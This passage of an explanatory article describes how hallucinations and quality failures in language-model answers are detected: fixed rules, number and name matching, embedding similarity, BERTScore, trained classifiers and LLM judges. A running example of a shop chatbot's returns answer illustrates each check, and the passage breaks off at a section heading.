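# Checking language-model outputs for quality and hallucination: rules, classifiers, entailment, citation verification and self-consistency

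## What does an output monitor check, and what counts as a hallucination?

An output monitor is a program that automatically checks the answers of a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Companies use these models to answer customers, summarise documents and search the web, usually producing too many answers for staff to read. The monitor checks for answers that are malformed, off the subject, incomplete or untrue. Most research concerns untrue answers, called *hallucinations*, in which a model presents something as fact that is false or that the model's source does not support.

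Such checks are needed even when a model has been tested before release. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that a model can respond differently to the same input and that controlled tests cannot reproduce everything real users do. They define monitoring as any measurement of a system once it is at least partly in use, including its server reliability, security and legal compliance. Checking the text of answers is one part of this work.

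The following example is invented. An online shop runs a chatbot, and the chatbot receives the shop's returns policy along with each customer's question. The policy reads:

> Customers may return items within 30 days of delivery. Opened software is not refundable. We pay refunds within 10 working days.

A customer asks how returns work, and the chatbot's answer contains four claims. A *claim* is the smallest statement in an answer that can be true or false on its own.

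1. You have 30 days from delivery to return an item.
2. Refunds arrive within 5 working days.
3. You can exchange opened software for store credit.
4. This follows section 4 of the "Consumer Returns Act 2019" (with a link).

There is no Consumer Returns Act 2019.

### Where the monitor sits

A monitor can block an answer before it reaches the user. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a check, offered by Amazon's cloud division, that scores each answer for agreement with the source and, separately, for relevance to the question. If the customer sets both thresholds at 0.7, the system blocks any answer that scores below 0.7 on either. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, the manual for a library called NeMo Guardrails, also describes a warning mode, in which the user gets the answer with a note that it may not be accurate.

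A check in this position must run quickly. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a paper on a guardrail for AI agents, sets a target of 100 milliseconds per check. On a single accelerator chip, 90% of calls met that target at every load tested, but the slowest 1% missed it once traffic reached 30 requests a second. Many chatbots also stream their answers, displaying words as the model produces them, which makes checking harder. AWS warns that its relevance check may mark a streamed answer as irrelevant only after the user has received all of it.

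Some monitors check an answer while the model is still writing it. The system in *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) attaches a small classifier to the model's internal state and updates a hallucination-risk score as the text is generated. Such a monitor must quickly raise an alarm or stay silent, without a label showing whether the answer is bad. According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), false alarms interrupt users for no reason, and missed errors give the operator a false sense of security.

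Other monitors check logged traffic afterwards. Microsoft's Foundry platform, for instance, scores a sample of live traffic and alerts staff when outputs fall below a quality threshold. This is too late for the person who has already read the answer, but the check can take minutes, use a more expensive model and pass hard cases to people. It also depends on what the organisation has kept. The routine metrics in *Persona Guardrail* include identifiers and aggregate measurements but no raw prompts or responses, so nobody could work out from such records alone which answers contained hallucinations.

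### What the monitor has to work with

The monitor always receives the answer, usually the question, and often a source. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search system fetches documents for the question and adds them to the model's prompt, and the monitor can compare the answer with those documents. The shop's chatbot works similarly, with the returns policy as its only document. The AWS check requires a source, a question and an answer.

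When there is no source to check against, the monitor can run the same prompt through the model again. NVIDIA's library generates two extra answers by default and uses a language model to check whether the original is consistent with them. Each extra answer, generated with randomness switched on, is called a *sample*.

Two further kinds of evidence come from inside the model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each. A low probability on a name or date can be a sign of guesswork. The model's hidden states, the numbers its layers compute, carry more information, but normally only whoever runs the model can read them. A shop that uses a model through another company's interface may not get the probabilities either.

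Finally, a monitor can check outside sources by following a link or searching a database. In the shop's case, this is the direct way to find out that the Act does not exist, since the returns policy mentions no legislation.

The errors a detector can find depend heavily on which of these it uses. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) concludes that no single approach does well everywhere. For example, checks against retrieved evidence work less well when the evidence is poor, and checks on the model's confidence often miss confident errors.

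### General quality is a separate matter

An answer can be bad without containing a hallucination. Microsoft's guidance on choosing metrics lists relevance, fluency and coherence under quality, and groundedness, which means agreement with verified source data, under factual accuracy. AWS illustrates the difference with a source that names London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan. If a user asks for the capital of Japan, "The capital of UK is London" is true and supported by the source but doesn't answer the question, while "The capital of Japan is London" is relevant but wrong.

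The shop's answer would probably score well for fluency and relevance, but it is incomplete because it never tells the customer that opened software is not refundable. A detector that checks the answer claim by claim would miss this omission, because it checks only what the answer says.

### Faithfulness and factuality

*Faithfulness* is agreement with a given source text, even if that text is false, while *factuality* is agreement with the world, regardless of any source. Researchers use "hallucination" for failures of either kind, partly because the word's meaning has widened over time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that machine-translation researchers first used it for translations unrelated to the original sentence, and summarisation researchers then used it for summaries with unsupported content. When later models answered questions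 without a source document, the word came to cover ordinary factual errors too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses it in this later sense, for "plausible falsehoods".

Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of the papers defined it as a confident or plausible error, and researchers still dispute whether answering "I don't know" counts.

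An answer can be faithful to its source and still be false. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published a post on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, based on a South Dakota championship that never took place. A day later, Google's AI-generated answer ranked him first and cited the championship, according to a New York Times article that the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). A faithfulness check would have passed Google's answer because it agreed with its source.

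An unfaithful answer can also be true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that receives a text dating Google's founding to 2001 and answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the text.

True but unsupported content is common. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 machine-written summaries of BBC articles. It found 441 items that were true but not supported by the article, and 421 that were neither supported nor factual. Treating every unsupported item in those summaries as false would have been wrong about half the time. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of BBC summaries, found that over 90% of the added material was erroneous.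 Cao's team counted single items, while Maynez's team counted marked stretches of text. The teams also studied different models, and Maynez's team found that pretrained models produced the highest share of true additions.

The two properties also need different detectors. Cao and colleagues tested a simple measure of word overlap between summary and article. It identified unsupported items with 92.9% accuracy, almost the same as their own method at 93.1%, but was only 81.3% accurate at identifying whether an item was true. Their method, which also compares how probable the item is with and without the article, reached 91.0% on that second task.

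More recently, the startup Oumi tested AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, on 4,326 factual questions at the request of The New York Times. In February 2026, 91% of the summaries gave the correct answer, according to the Miami Herald reprint, but the linked pages did not fully support 56% of those correct answers, up from 37% in October 2025.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked but judged support on every claim in the summary, so the support test is harder to pass. Oumi also sells detection technology and used its own detector, checking only a small sample by hand. It compared each summary only with the passages that Google cited, though Google's system may have drawn on other text. Google objects that the benchmark contains errors and does not resemble real searches.

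Liu and colleagues propose to end the confusion by making every use of the word name its reference. In their scheme an evaluator first specifies a reference world *W* (a document, a database, the real world), the part of it that is relevant to the input, and a policy *P* for conflicts between sources. Each claim *c* in an answer to input *x* then gets a value:

*T*(*x*, *c*) ∈ {true, false, unknown}, relative to *W* and *P*.

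An answer counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false relative to *W*, the source of truth it is checked against. In one test case, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. That reply is a hallucination if *W* is the passage, but not if *W* is the real world.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination relative to the model's training data and input. Suppose that, after the 2024 Paris Games, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. Under this definition, it has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. The distinction is useful to someone studying why models fail, but of little use to a shop, which cannot inspect the training data and whose customers are misinformed either way. For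 questions about the shop's own rules, the policy text is the obvious reference, and faithfulness and factuality are nearly the same as long as the shop keeps that text up to date.

### Contradiction and addition

An answer can depart from its source by contradicting it or by adding to it. Alansari and Luqman illustrate this with the authorship of *Pride and Prejudice*. An answer that names Charles Dickens contradicts the reference text. If the answer instead correctly names Jane Austen but adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, that date is not in the reference text, though it may well be correct.

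Much of the literature calls contradictions *intrinsic* hallucinations and additions *extrinsic* ones, as Maynez and colleagues did. The labels are no longer used consistently. Bang and colleagues, for example, use "extrinsic" for content inconsistent with the training data. Classifying each claim as *supported*, *contradicted* or *not mentioned* avoids this ambiguity.

The verdicts depend on *entailment*. Text A entails text B if a reader who accepts A would conclude that B is true. A source supports a claim if it entails the claim, and contradicts the claim if it entails that the claim is false. Otherwise, the verdict is that the source does not mention the claim.

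The shop's policy supports claim 1. It contradicts claim 2, since it allows 10 working days for a refund, not the 5 given in the answer. The policy does not mention claim 3. It rules out refunds for opened software but contains nothing about store credit, which the shop might or might not offer. The policy does not mention claim 4 either, and, worse, that claim relies on a law that does not exist.

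Whether claim 3 is a hallucination depends on the definition. Liu and colleagues would mark it unknown and not count it as a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues count any content that the source does not support. AWS treats all new information as ungrounded, and the stricter of its two settings lowers the score even for reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. A shop has good reason to take the stricter view, because customers act on what its chatbot tells them. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages to a customer its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

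### Measuring a detector

A *detector* is any automatic check that gives an answer, a sentence or a claim a hallucination score or flag. To evaluate a detector, people label a set of claims by hand and compare its flags with their labels. The counts below are invented.

| | Hallucinated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

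*Precision* is the share of flags that are right, here 30 of 50, or 60%. *Recall* is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, 30 of 40, or 75%. The *false positive rate* is the share of sound claims that it flags by mistake, 20 of 160, or 12.5%. *F1* combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

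The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Accuracy is less informative. This detector is right on 170 of 200 claims, or 85%, but one that never flagged anything would still score 80%.

All of these figures change with the threshold at which a score becomes a flag, and precision also depends on how common hallucinations are in the traffic. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad answer above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. For example, if two bad answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the bad answer scores higher in five of the six possible bad-good pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

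None of these measures can be calculated from the monitor's own logs. A dashboard may show that a guardrail blocked 5% of answers last week, but *Persona Guardrail* points out that a block rate is not an error rate. Measuring how many of those blocks were mistakes, and how many bad answers got through, requires examples with known labels or a sample that someone has judged independently.

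## What can fixed rules and embedding similarity catch?

A fixed rule tests an answer against a condition a programmer has written, such as a maximum length or a ban on certain phrases. Most rules need no AI model, so they run almost instantly and cost almost nothing. They are also easy to audit, because the same answer always gets the same verdict and the log can record which rule failed and on which words. Embedding similarity takes a little more computation, because a small model has to turn each text into numbers, and its score doesn't show which words produced it.

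### Checks on form

Chatbots often return data to another program as well as prose to a reader. A *schema* lists the fields that the data must contain and the type of value each may hold. The shop might have its chatbot return `{"return_days": 30, "refund_days": 5}` and require both values to be whole numbers from 1 to 365. Validation rejects a missing field or the word "five", but it accepts 5 for `refund_days` even though the policy gives 10. Solatorio (2025) points out in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* that a fabricated number can be structurally valid.

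Other rules search the text for patterns that must or must not appear. The shop could require every answer about returns to contain "not refundable", which would catch the omission in the example answer. It could also forbid links to other websites and, if it never gives store credit, the phrase "store credit". These rules catch only errors that someone foresaw, and they are sensitive to wording. For example, the first rule would reject "We can't refund opened software", which is correct but lacks the required phrase.

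Length limits catch empty and overly long answers, and an answer that stops exactly at the model's output limit was probably cut off. Language identification, usually done by a small classifier that looks at letter sequences, catches an English reply to a French-speaking customer. It is less reliable on very short texts.

Models sometimes get stuck and repeat themselves. A rule can measure this with the share of word sequences that are repeats:

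repetition ratio = 1 − (distinct *n*-word sequences / all *n*-word sequences)

Suppose the chatbot writes "the refund is on its way" three times in a row. Those 18 words contain 15 overlapping four-word sequences, but only 6 are distinct, so the repetition ratio is 1 − 6/15 = 0.6. Ordinary prose of that length scores close to 0, though tables and legal text repeat phrases for good reason.

A list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", can be used to find replies that left a customer without an answer. A short pattern like "can't" would also match the answer "You can't get a refund on opened software", while a long one misses refusals that are worded differently. A refusal may also be correct if the policy doesn't cover the question.

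### Matching numbers, dates and names

None of these rules compares the answer with the source. A more useful rule extracts every number, date and name from the answer and checks whether each appears in the source. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) supports starting with these items, because it found that the summarisation models of the time most often got names, numbers and pronouns wrong, and negations less often.

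The shop's policy contains the numbers 30 and 10. Claim 1 gives 30 days and passes. Claim 2 gives 5 working days, and the rule flags it because 5 is not in the policy. Claim 4 also fails, because the policy contains neither "4" nor "2019". The program has to compare whole numbers, because a search for the character "3" would find a match inside "30".

If the chatbot had written "thirty days", a character-by-character comparison would flag a correct claim. The program therefore has to *normalise* values first, turning "thirty" and "30.0" into 30, "two weeks" into 14 days, and all dates into one format. Some values stay ambiguous, such as 03/04/2026, which is in April in Britain and in March in the United States. *MARCH* (2026) uses a language model for this step, prompting it to turn each important number in an answer into a question whose answer is a bare numeral, with no percentage sign,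 no "k" for thousands and no word such as "fifty". The question must include enough context to have only one correct answer, which keeps the number attached to what it measures. This requires a model call, and the result is less predictable than a rule's.

The operator must also decide how close a match has to be. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) passes an answer only if every statistic it quotes exactly matches the retrieved data. Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, proposes a choice of policies. If *v* is the number in the answer and *v\** the number on record, both in the same unit, a policy may allow:

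- an exact match, *v* = *v\**;
- a rounded match, where the two agree to a set number of decimal places;
- an equivalent form, such as "5K" for 5,000;
- an approximate match, |*v* − *v\**| ≤ max(δ, ρ|*v\**|), if the answer includes a word such as "about". Here δ is a fixed margin and ρ a proportional one.

Solatorio's example is the Philippines' economic growth in 2024, officially 5.7%. An answer of 6% passes if the policy allows rounding to whole numbers, but fails if it requires an exact match, as it would for a medical dose. In this design, the model attaches a record's identifier to each number it writes. The program then looks up one record per number, so the work grows only in proportion to the count of numbers. Numbers without identifiers stay unverified, so a model that often omits them leaves much of its answer unchecked.

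For names, a program called a named-entity recogniser first picks out the people, places, organisations and the like. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the usual score:

entity precision = names in the answer that also appear in the source / all names in the answer

In that version, a name of several words counts as found if any part of it appears in the source. This sensibly accepts "Ms Smith" for "Jane Smith". But it would also accept the invented "Consumer Returns Act 2019" if the shop's policy had the heading "Consumer Returns". *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026) applies the same ratio to summaries of Indian court judgments and warns that it is only as good as the recogniser. The check skips any name that the recogniser misses.

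Matching works well for finding items that the source lacks, as the word-overlap measure of Cao and colleagues did on news summaries. It fails when the item is in the source but belongs to something else. An answer that allowed 10 days for returns and 30 working days for refunds would get both periods wrong, even though both numbers are in the policy. *LAVA* (2026), a paper on auditing financial documents, describes a real system making this error. One document had no start date, and the system's well-formed output filled the field with 14 October 2011, which appeared in the document as the payment date.

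Matching can also flag correct answers. If a customer's parcel arrived on 1 March, the last day for returns is 31 March, a date that the policy doesn't contain. Matching can't check claim 3, which offers store credit for opened software, because the claim contains no numbers or names.

### Similarity between embeddings

Claim 3 calls for a comparison of meaning, and embeddings offer a cheap approximation. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. The usual measure of closeness between embeddings **a** and **b** is *cosine similarity*:

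cos(**a**, **b**) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

Here ‖**a**‖ is the length of **a**, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the toy embeddings (1, 2) and (2, 1), the result is 4/5, or 0.8. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

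A monitor can check relevance by comparing the answer with the question. If the question is about returns, a reply about delivery charges should score lower than one about refunds.

It can also compare the answer with the source. When there are several source documents, Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, takes the one most similar to the answer and subtracts that similarity from 1, so that a higher score means a more suspicious answer:

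score = 1 − max cos(answer, document)

Finally, it can look for *drift*, a change in live traffic compared with a reference set, such as the answers that staff reviewed before launch. A simple method is to average the embeddings in each set and calculate 1 minus the cosine between the two averages. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), an audit of cosine thresholds in AI software, found that one vendor recommends 0.15 as the point at which drift becomes meaningful. A rise gives staff a reason to look at the traffic, because customers may have started asking about a new product or a model update may have changed the style of the answers. But if the chatbot began writing 5 instead of 10 in every answer about refunds, the average would hardly move. Drift can also weaken the other embedding checks. Alansari and Luqman report that embedding-based detection can get worse on unfamiliar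 subjects and in languages with little training data.

### BERTScore: matching token by token

One embedding for a whole answer can bury the detail of a single sentence. *BERTScore*, introduced by Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, uses an embedding for each token instead. They designed it to compare a machine translation or image caption with one written by a person. A monitor can put the source in place of that human reference. The calculation runs as follows:

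1. Split both texts into tokens.
2. Use a language model such as BERT to compute an embedding for each token in its context, so that "return" gets different numbers in "return an item" and "return on investment".
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between every token in the answer and every token in the reference.
4. For each answer token, keep the highest similarity. The average of these is the precision, *P*.
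5. For each reference token, do the same in the other direction. This average is the recall, *R*.
6. Combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean.

Users can give rare words more weight. Because the scores tend to fall in a narrow range, users can also rescale them to (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*), where *b* is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. For a monitor, precision is usually more useful than recall, since a short answer doesn't need to cover everything in a long source.

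BERTScore handles rewording better than older measures that count shared words. For the reference "people like foreign cars", those measures gave "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

The same tolerance hides errors. If an answer says "Refunds arrive within 5 working days" and the policy says "We pay refunds within 10 working days", the token "5" will probably match "10", another number in the same position. Suppose the six answer tokens have best similarities of 0.95, 0.70, 0.97, 0.88 (for "5"), 0.98 and 0.98, all invented figures. Precision is 0.91, and it would be about 0.93 if the answer had the correct number and that token scored 0.98, so the wrong number lowers precision less than the harmless choice of "arrive" does.

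### Why similarity is weak evidence of truth

Embedding models learn to place texts with similar vocabulary and subject matter together, whether or not they are true. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) gives the example of a question about Australia's capital. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both Australian cities that fit the question, so embedding similarity provides little basis for choosing the right one.

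Reversing a sentence's meaning also tends to take fewer changes than rewording it. In Frias's test texts, reversed instructions shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, while faithful rewrites shared about 6%. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using a long sentence about grant funding. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity to the original of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

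Frias also audited a working "drift guard", a check on whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same thing. It raised an alarm when cosine similarity fell below 0.60. It flagged none of the 56 meaning-changing rewrites Frias tested, because the lowest scored 0.832. Changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" still scored 0.9608. Changes from "must" to "should" and changes of quantity were among the hardest to tell from faithful rewrites, harder than negations.

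Embeddings in general represent numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each paired with two answers that differed only in a number, such as 20% and 5%. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Writing the numbers as words helped most models only slightly. Removing the surrounding context also helped, which suggests that the rest of a sentence obscures the number in the embedding.

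BERTScore has the same problem. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that it gives 0.97 to a pair of sentences reporting revenue increases of 2% and 20%. It also rates 4% and 40% as more alike than 3.56% and 4%. The tokeniser splits "3.56" into pieces, while "4" closely matches "40". BERTScore is somewhat sensitive to numbers. When Huang and colleagues randomly altered a number in a sentence, it ranked the nearest variant above the farthest 92% of the time. But across different sentences, with changes such as an extra decimal place or a shifted date, its ranking was no better than chance. This matters for a monitor, which has to apply one threshold to all sentences.

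Negation also has little effect on BERTScore. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) altered human reference translations and measured how far the score of an unchanged machine translation fell. Adding or removing a negation lowered BERTScore by 0.011 on average, compared with 0.094 for typing errors that left the meaning intact. In *MedMeta* (2026), language models wrote conclusions from medical studies, first using the true findings and then using negated ones. The average BERTScores differed by at most 0.01, and for four of the six model set-ups, the conclusions from negated findings scored slightly higher.

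Embeddings do carry some information about reversals. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same amount of shared wording, the two best embedding models told them apart with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. A fixed cutoff is hard to use, though, because the best cutoff shifts with the amount of shared wording. At five thresholds taken from existing software, the average detection rate across the two classes never exceeded 70%, where chance is 50%. One of these thresholds was 0.8, the default at which a tool in the popular LlamaIndex library accepts an answer as correct. The test sets were small, with 10 pairs per condition, and a single person labelled them, so the percentages are rough.

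### Tests on real hallucinations

Testing a detector on altered sentences can show what it misses, but not how often models make such errors. Sinha tested a detector on four datasets. For Natural Questions, he or she made false answers by swapping answers between questions. HaluEval contains false answers that ChatGPT was told to write. RAGTruth's document-based answers and WikiBio's short biographies contain errors that models made without being told to.

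The detector averaged three scores: the cosine score above, an entailment model's estimate of support, and the share of answer tokens with no similar token in the source. For each dataset, Sinha used known hallucinations to set a threshold that would flag about 95% of them, then counted how many faithful answers the detector also flagged.

| Dataset | Hallucinations flagged | Faithful answers flagged |
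|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | 96.5% | 50% |

The threshold was 0.474 on Natural Questions and only 0.060 on HaluEval, where false and faithful answers had nearly the same average score. Cosine alone also flagged every faithful HaluEval answer. Lowering the target to catching 80% of hallucinations still left a false positive rate of 90%. A small language model acting as a judge flagged only 7% of the faithful answers, though it caught just 67% of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that the embedding method would flag about 78% of the faithful answers at the same catch rate.

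RAGTruth is the best guide here for a chatbot that answers from documents. Only 65 of its test answers were faithful, so the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 95%. Even at 77%, the detector would be useless in practice. At the measured rates, if it checked the 200 claims from the first section, 40 of them hallucinated, it would flag 38 hallucinations and 140 sound claims. Its precision would be 21%, compared with 20% for flagging every claim. The WikiBio figure is even less certain, since only about 8% of its 238 texts were faithful.

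A fixed similarity threshold does no better. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) flagged an answer whenever its cosine similarity to the source was below 0.5. This caught 51% of hallucinated dialogue summaries, but about four in five flags were wrong. On biomedical questions, it caught 92% of hallucinated answers, with a little over half of the flags wrong. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) tested cosine similarity on 5,000 answers and measured an AUROC of about 0.41, slightly worse than guessing.

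Some published results look much better. Marín found that similarity between question and answer reached an AUROC of 0.941 on HaluEval. On TruthfulQA, which pairs a true answer to each question with one that repeats a common misconception, the AUROC was only 0.365, so the false answers were usually closer to the question. Marín suspects that high scores on HaluEval come from traces left by the instruction to write something false. To test this, Marín had a person answer 212 questions from memory, without knowing the answers, and paired each attempt with a correct answer of similar length. Four embedding models placed the correct answer closer to the question in 69% to 78% of pairs, compared with 88% to 97% on HaluEval. One person wrote all the invented answers, so results might differ with another writer.

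### The four claims

The table applies each check to each claim in the returns example. The similarity entries are predictions based on the tests above, not measurements.

| Check | 1. 30 days to return (sound) | 2. Refund in 5 working days | 3. Store credit for software | 4. Invented Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema, length, language, repetition, refusal | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
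| Forbidden patterns | Passes | Passes | Flagged if the shop bans the phrase | Flagged if the shop bans outside links |
| Number matching | Passes, if normalised | Flagged | Passes | Flagged |
| Name matching | Passes | Passes | Passes | Flagged |
| Similarity to the question | Passes | Probably passes | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Similarity to the source, including BERTScore | Passes | Probably passes | Probably passes | Uncertain |

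The table omits drift monitoring because it doesn't judge individual answers. The flags on claim 4 show only that the policy doesn't mention the Act, and none of these checks tests whether the link opens. Claim 3 reuses the policy's vocabulary and contains no number or name to look up, so it passes unless the shop has banned the phrase.

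## How do trained classifiers and language-model judges grade an answer?

Rules and embedding similarity would probably miss claim 3 of the shop's answer, the offer of store credit. A check that processes the policy and the answer together is more likely to catch it. Developers can build such a check either by training a classifier on answers that people have already graded or by writing grading instructions for a large language model, which then acts as a *judge*.

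### Training a classifier

A classifier that gives each answer a hallucination score takes five steps to build.

1. People label a set of answers, each with its question and source, as 1 (hallucinated) or 0 (sound).
2. An *encoder*, a language model that reads text without writing any, turns the source, question and answer into a list of numbers, **h**.
3. An *output layer* multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, *p*.
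4. Training adjusts the weights in both parts to reduce the *loss*, a penalty that grows as the probability moves away from the label.
5. The developer chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags any answer that scores above it.

With output weights **w**, a constant *b* and the label *y*, the usual formulas are:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + *b*))

loss = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

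If a classifier gives a hallucinated answer a 0.9 probability of being hallucinated, the loss is 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, the loss rises to 2.30, so confident mistakes influence training the most.

The encoder has an advantage over embedding similarity because it processes the answer and the source together. A similarity check turns each text into numbers separately and then compares them. In a classifier, the numbers for "5" in the answer can depend on the "10" in the policy, and the output layer can learn during training to treat this combination as a sign of an error.

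The labels determine what the classifier detects. With labels for rudeness or missing information, the same design becomes a quality check. A later section covers classifiers that read the answering model's hidden states instead of its text.

### Marking the unsupported words

A single score for the shop's answer would not show which of its four claims is wrong. A *token classifier* solves this by applying the output layer to every token. LettuceDetect (Kovács and Recski, 2025) is a free detector that works this way. It takes the source, the question and the answer, in that order and separated by markers, up to a total of 4,096 tokens. Its encoder is ModernBERT, a faster successor to BERT that can process longer texts. Earlier detectors of this type started from an NLI model, but Kovács and Recski trained ModernBERT directly.

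RAGTruth is a set of 18,000 answers in which people marked the unsupported passages. According to one source text, the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%. A model wrote "highest 75%", and the annotators marked just those words. Number matching would have missed this error, because 75% appears in the source.

In training, each answer token has the label 1 if it lies inside a marked passage and 0 otherwise. The loss covers only the answer tokens, although the encoder also reads the source and question. *Turk-LettuceDetect* (2025) trains three encoders for Turkish answers with the same kind of loss.

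LettuceDetect gives each token in a new answer a probability of being unsupported and joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into a highlighted *span*. Suppose the tokens of claim 2 get these invented scores: "Refunds" 0.03, "arrive" 0.08, "within" 0.10, "5" 0.94, "working" 0.61 and "days" 0.38. The detector would highlight "5 working". The boundary is slightly off, but staff would see where to look. The monitor can flag the whole answer if it has at least one span.

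Kovács and Recski report the following scores for the larger of their two models, counting whole answers on RAGTruth's test set.

| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from web passages | 65.9% | 75.0% | 70.2% |
| Describing a business from its data | 90.5% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| Summarising news | 64.0% | 55.9% | 59.7% |
| All three | 80.4% | 78.1% | 79.2% |

Finding the exact hallucinated words is harder. F1 was 58.9%, measured by how many characters the highlighted spans shared with the spans humans had marked. For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, reached an F1 of 63.4% on whole answers with a plain grading prompt. It caught 98% of the hallucinated answers, but more than half of its flags were wrong.

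These scores hold only for material like the training data. *RAGognizer* (2026) measured LettuceDetect's AUROC on single tokens at 0.956 on one question-answering dataset, but at 0.610 and 0.690 on two others. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that extends the method to computer code, found that the original detector's F1 for marked characters fell to 0.17. Its F1 for whole answers was 0.68, about the same as it would have got by flagging every answer. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the share of answers with errors, and half of the test answers had errors, so the result would have been 0.67.

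Retraining helped a great deal. A new detector is a language model with two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained to list the unsupported spans. It reached 0.60 on code and raised the RAGTruth score to 81.8%. An encoder with 307 million parameters, trained on the same data, reached 0.51 on code.

The training labels came mostly from a program. Kovács and colleagues started with correct answers and had a language model propose small wrong replacements, so the program could label exactly which characters were false. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) also used a language model to write labelled false answers, then trained detectors for Danish and Icelandic on them. This is much cheaper than human annotation, but the errors are artificial, like those in HaluEval. The retrained detectors also have an advantage in Kovács and colleagues' comparison, because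 most of the test errors came from the same process.

### Writing a prompt for a judge

A judge needs no training, only a prompt, which usually has four parts. For the shop, it might read:

The judge model is given a rubric, the returns policy, the chatbot's answer, which makes four claims, and a verdict format. Following the rubric, it splits the answer into claims and marks each one "supported" if the policy states or implies it, "contradicted" if the policy rules it out, and "not mentioned" otherwise. It must use only the policy, not its own knowledge. For each claim, it returns the verdict and the sentence of the policy that decides it, as JSON.

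The fixed format lets a program read the verdicts. A good judge should mark claim 3 "not mentioned". The prompt that Kovács and colleagues used has the same parts: a definition of a hallucinated span, a list of three categories (contradiction, fabricated reference and unsupported addition), and an instruction to quote each span word for word so that a program can find it in the answer.

A prompt with only instructions is *zero-shot*, and one that also includes graded examples is *few-shot*. An operator can collect several verdicts, from repeated runs or different models, and take the *majority vote*. Voting should remove some random mistakes, but it does not help when the judges tend to make the same mistake.

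Large zero-shot judges can fail badly on unfamiliar material. In the code test, Kovács and colleagues tried models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, and neither scored above 0.22. The judges often marked correct new code as fabricated because it did not appear in the source files, even though the task was to write new code. On encyclopedia pages, the 120-billion-parameter model scored 0.66, while the trained two-billion-parameter detector scored 0.82.

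### FaithJudge: examples from the same article

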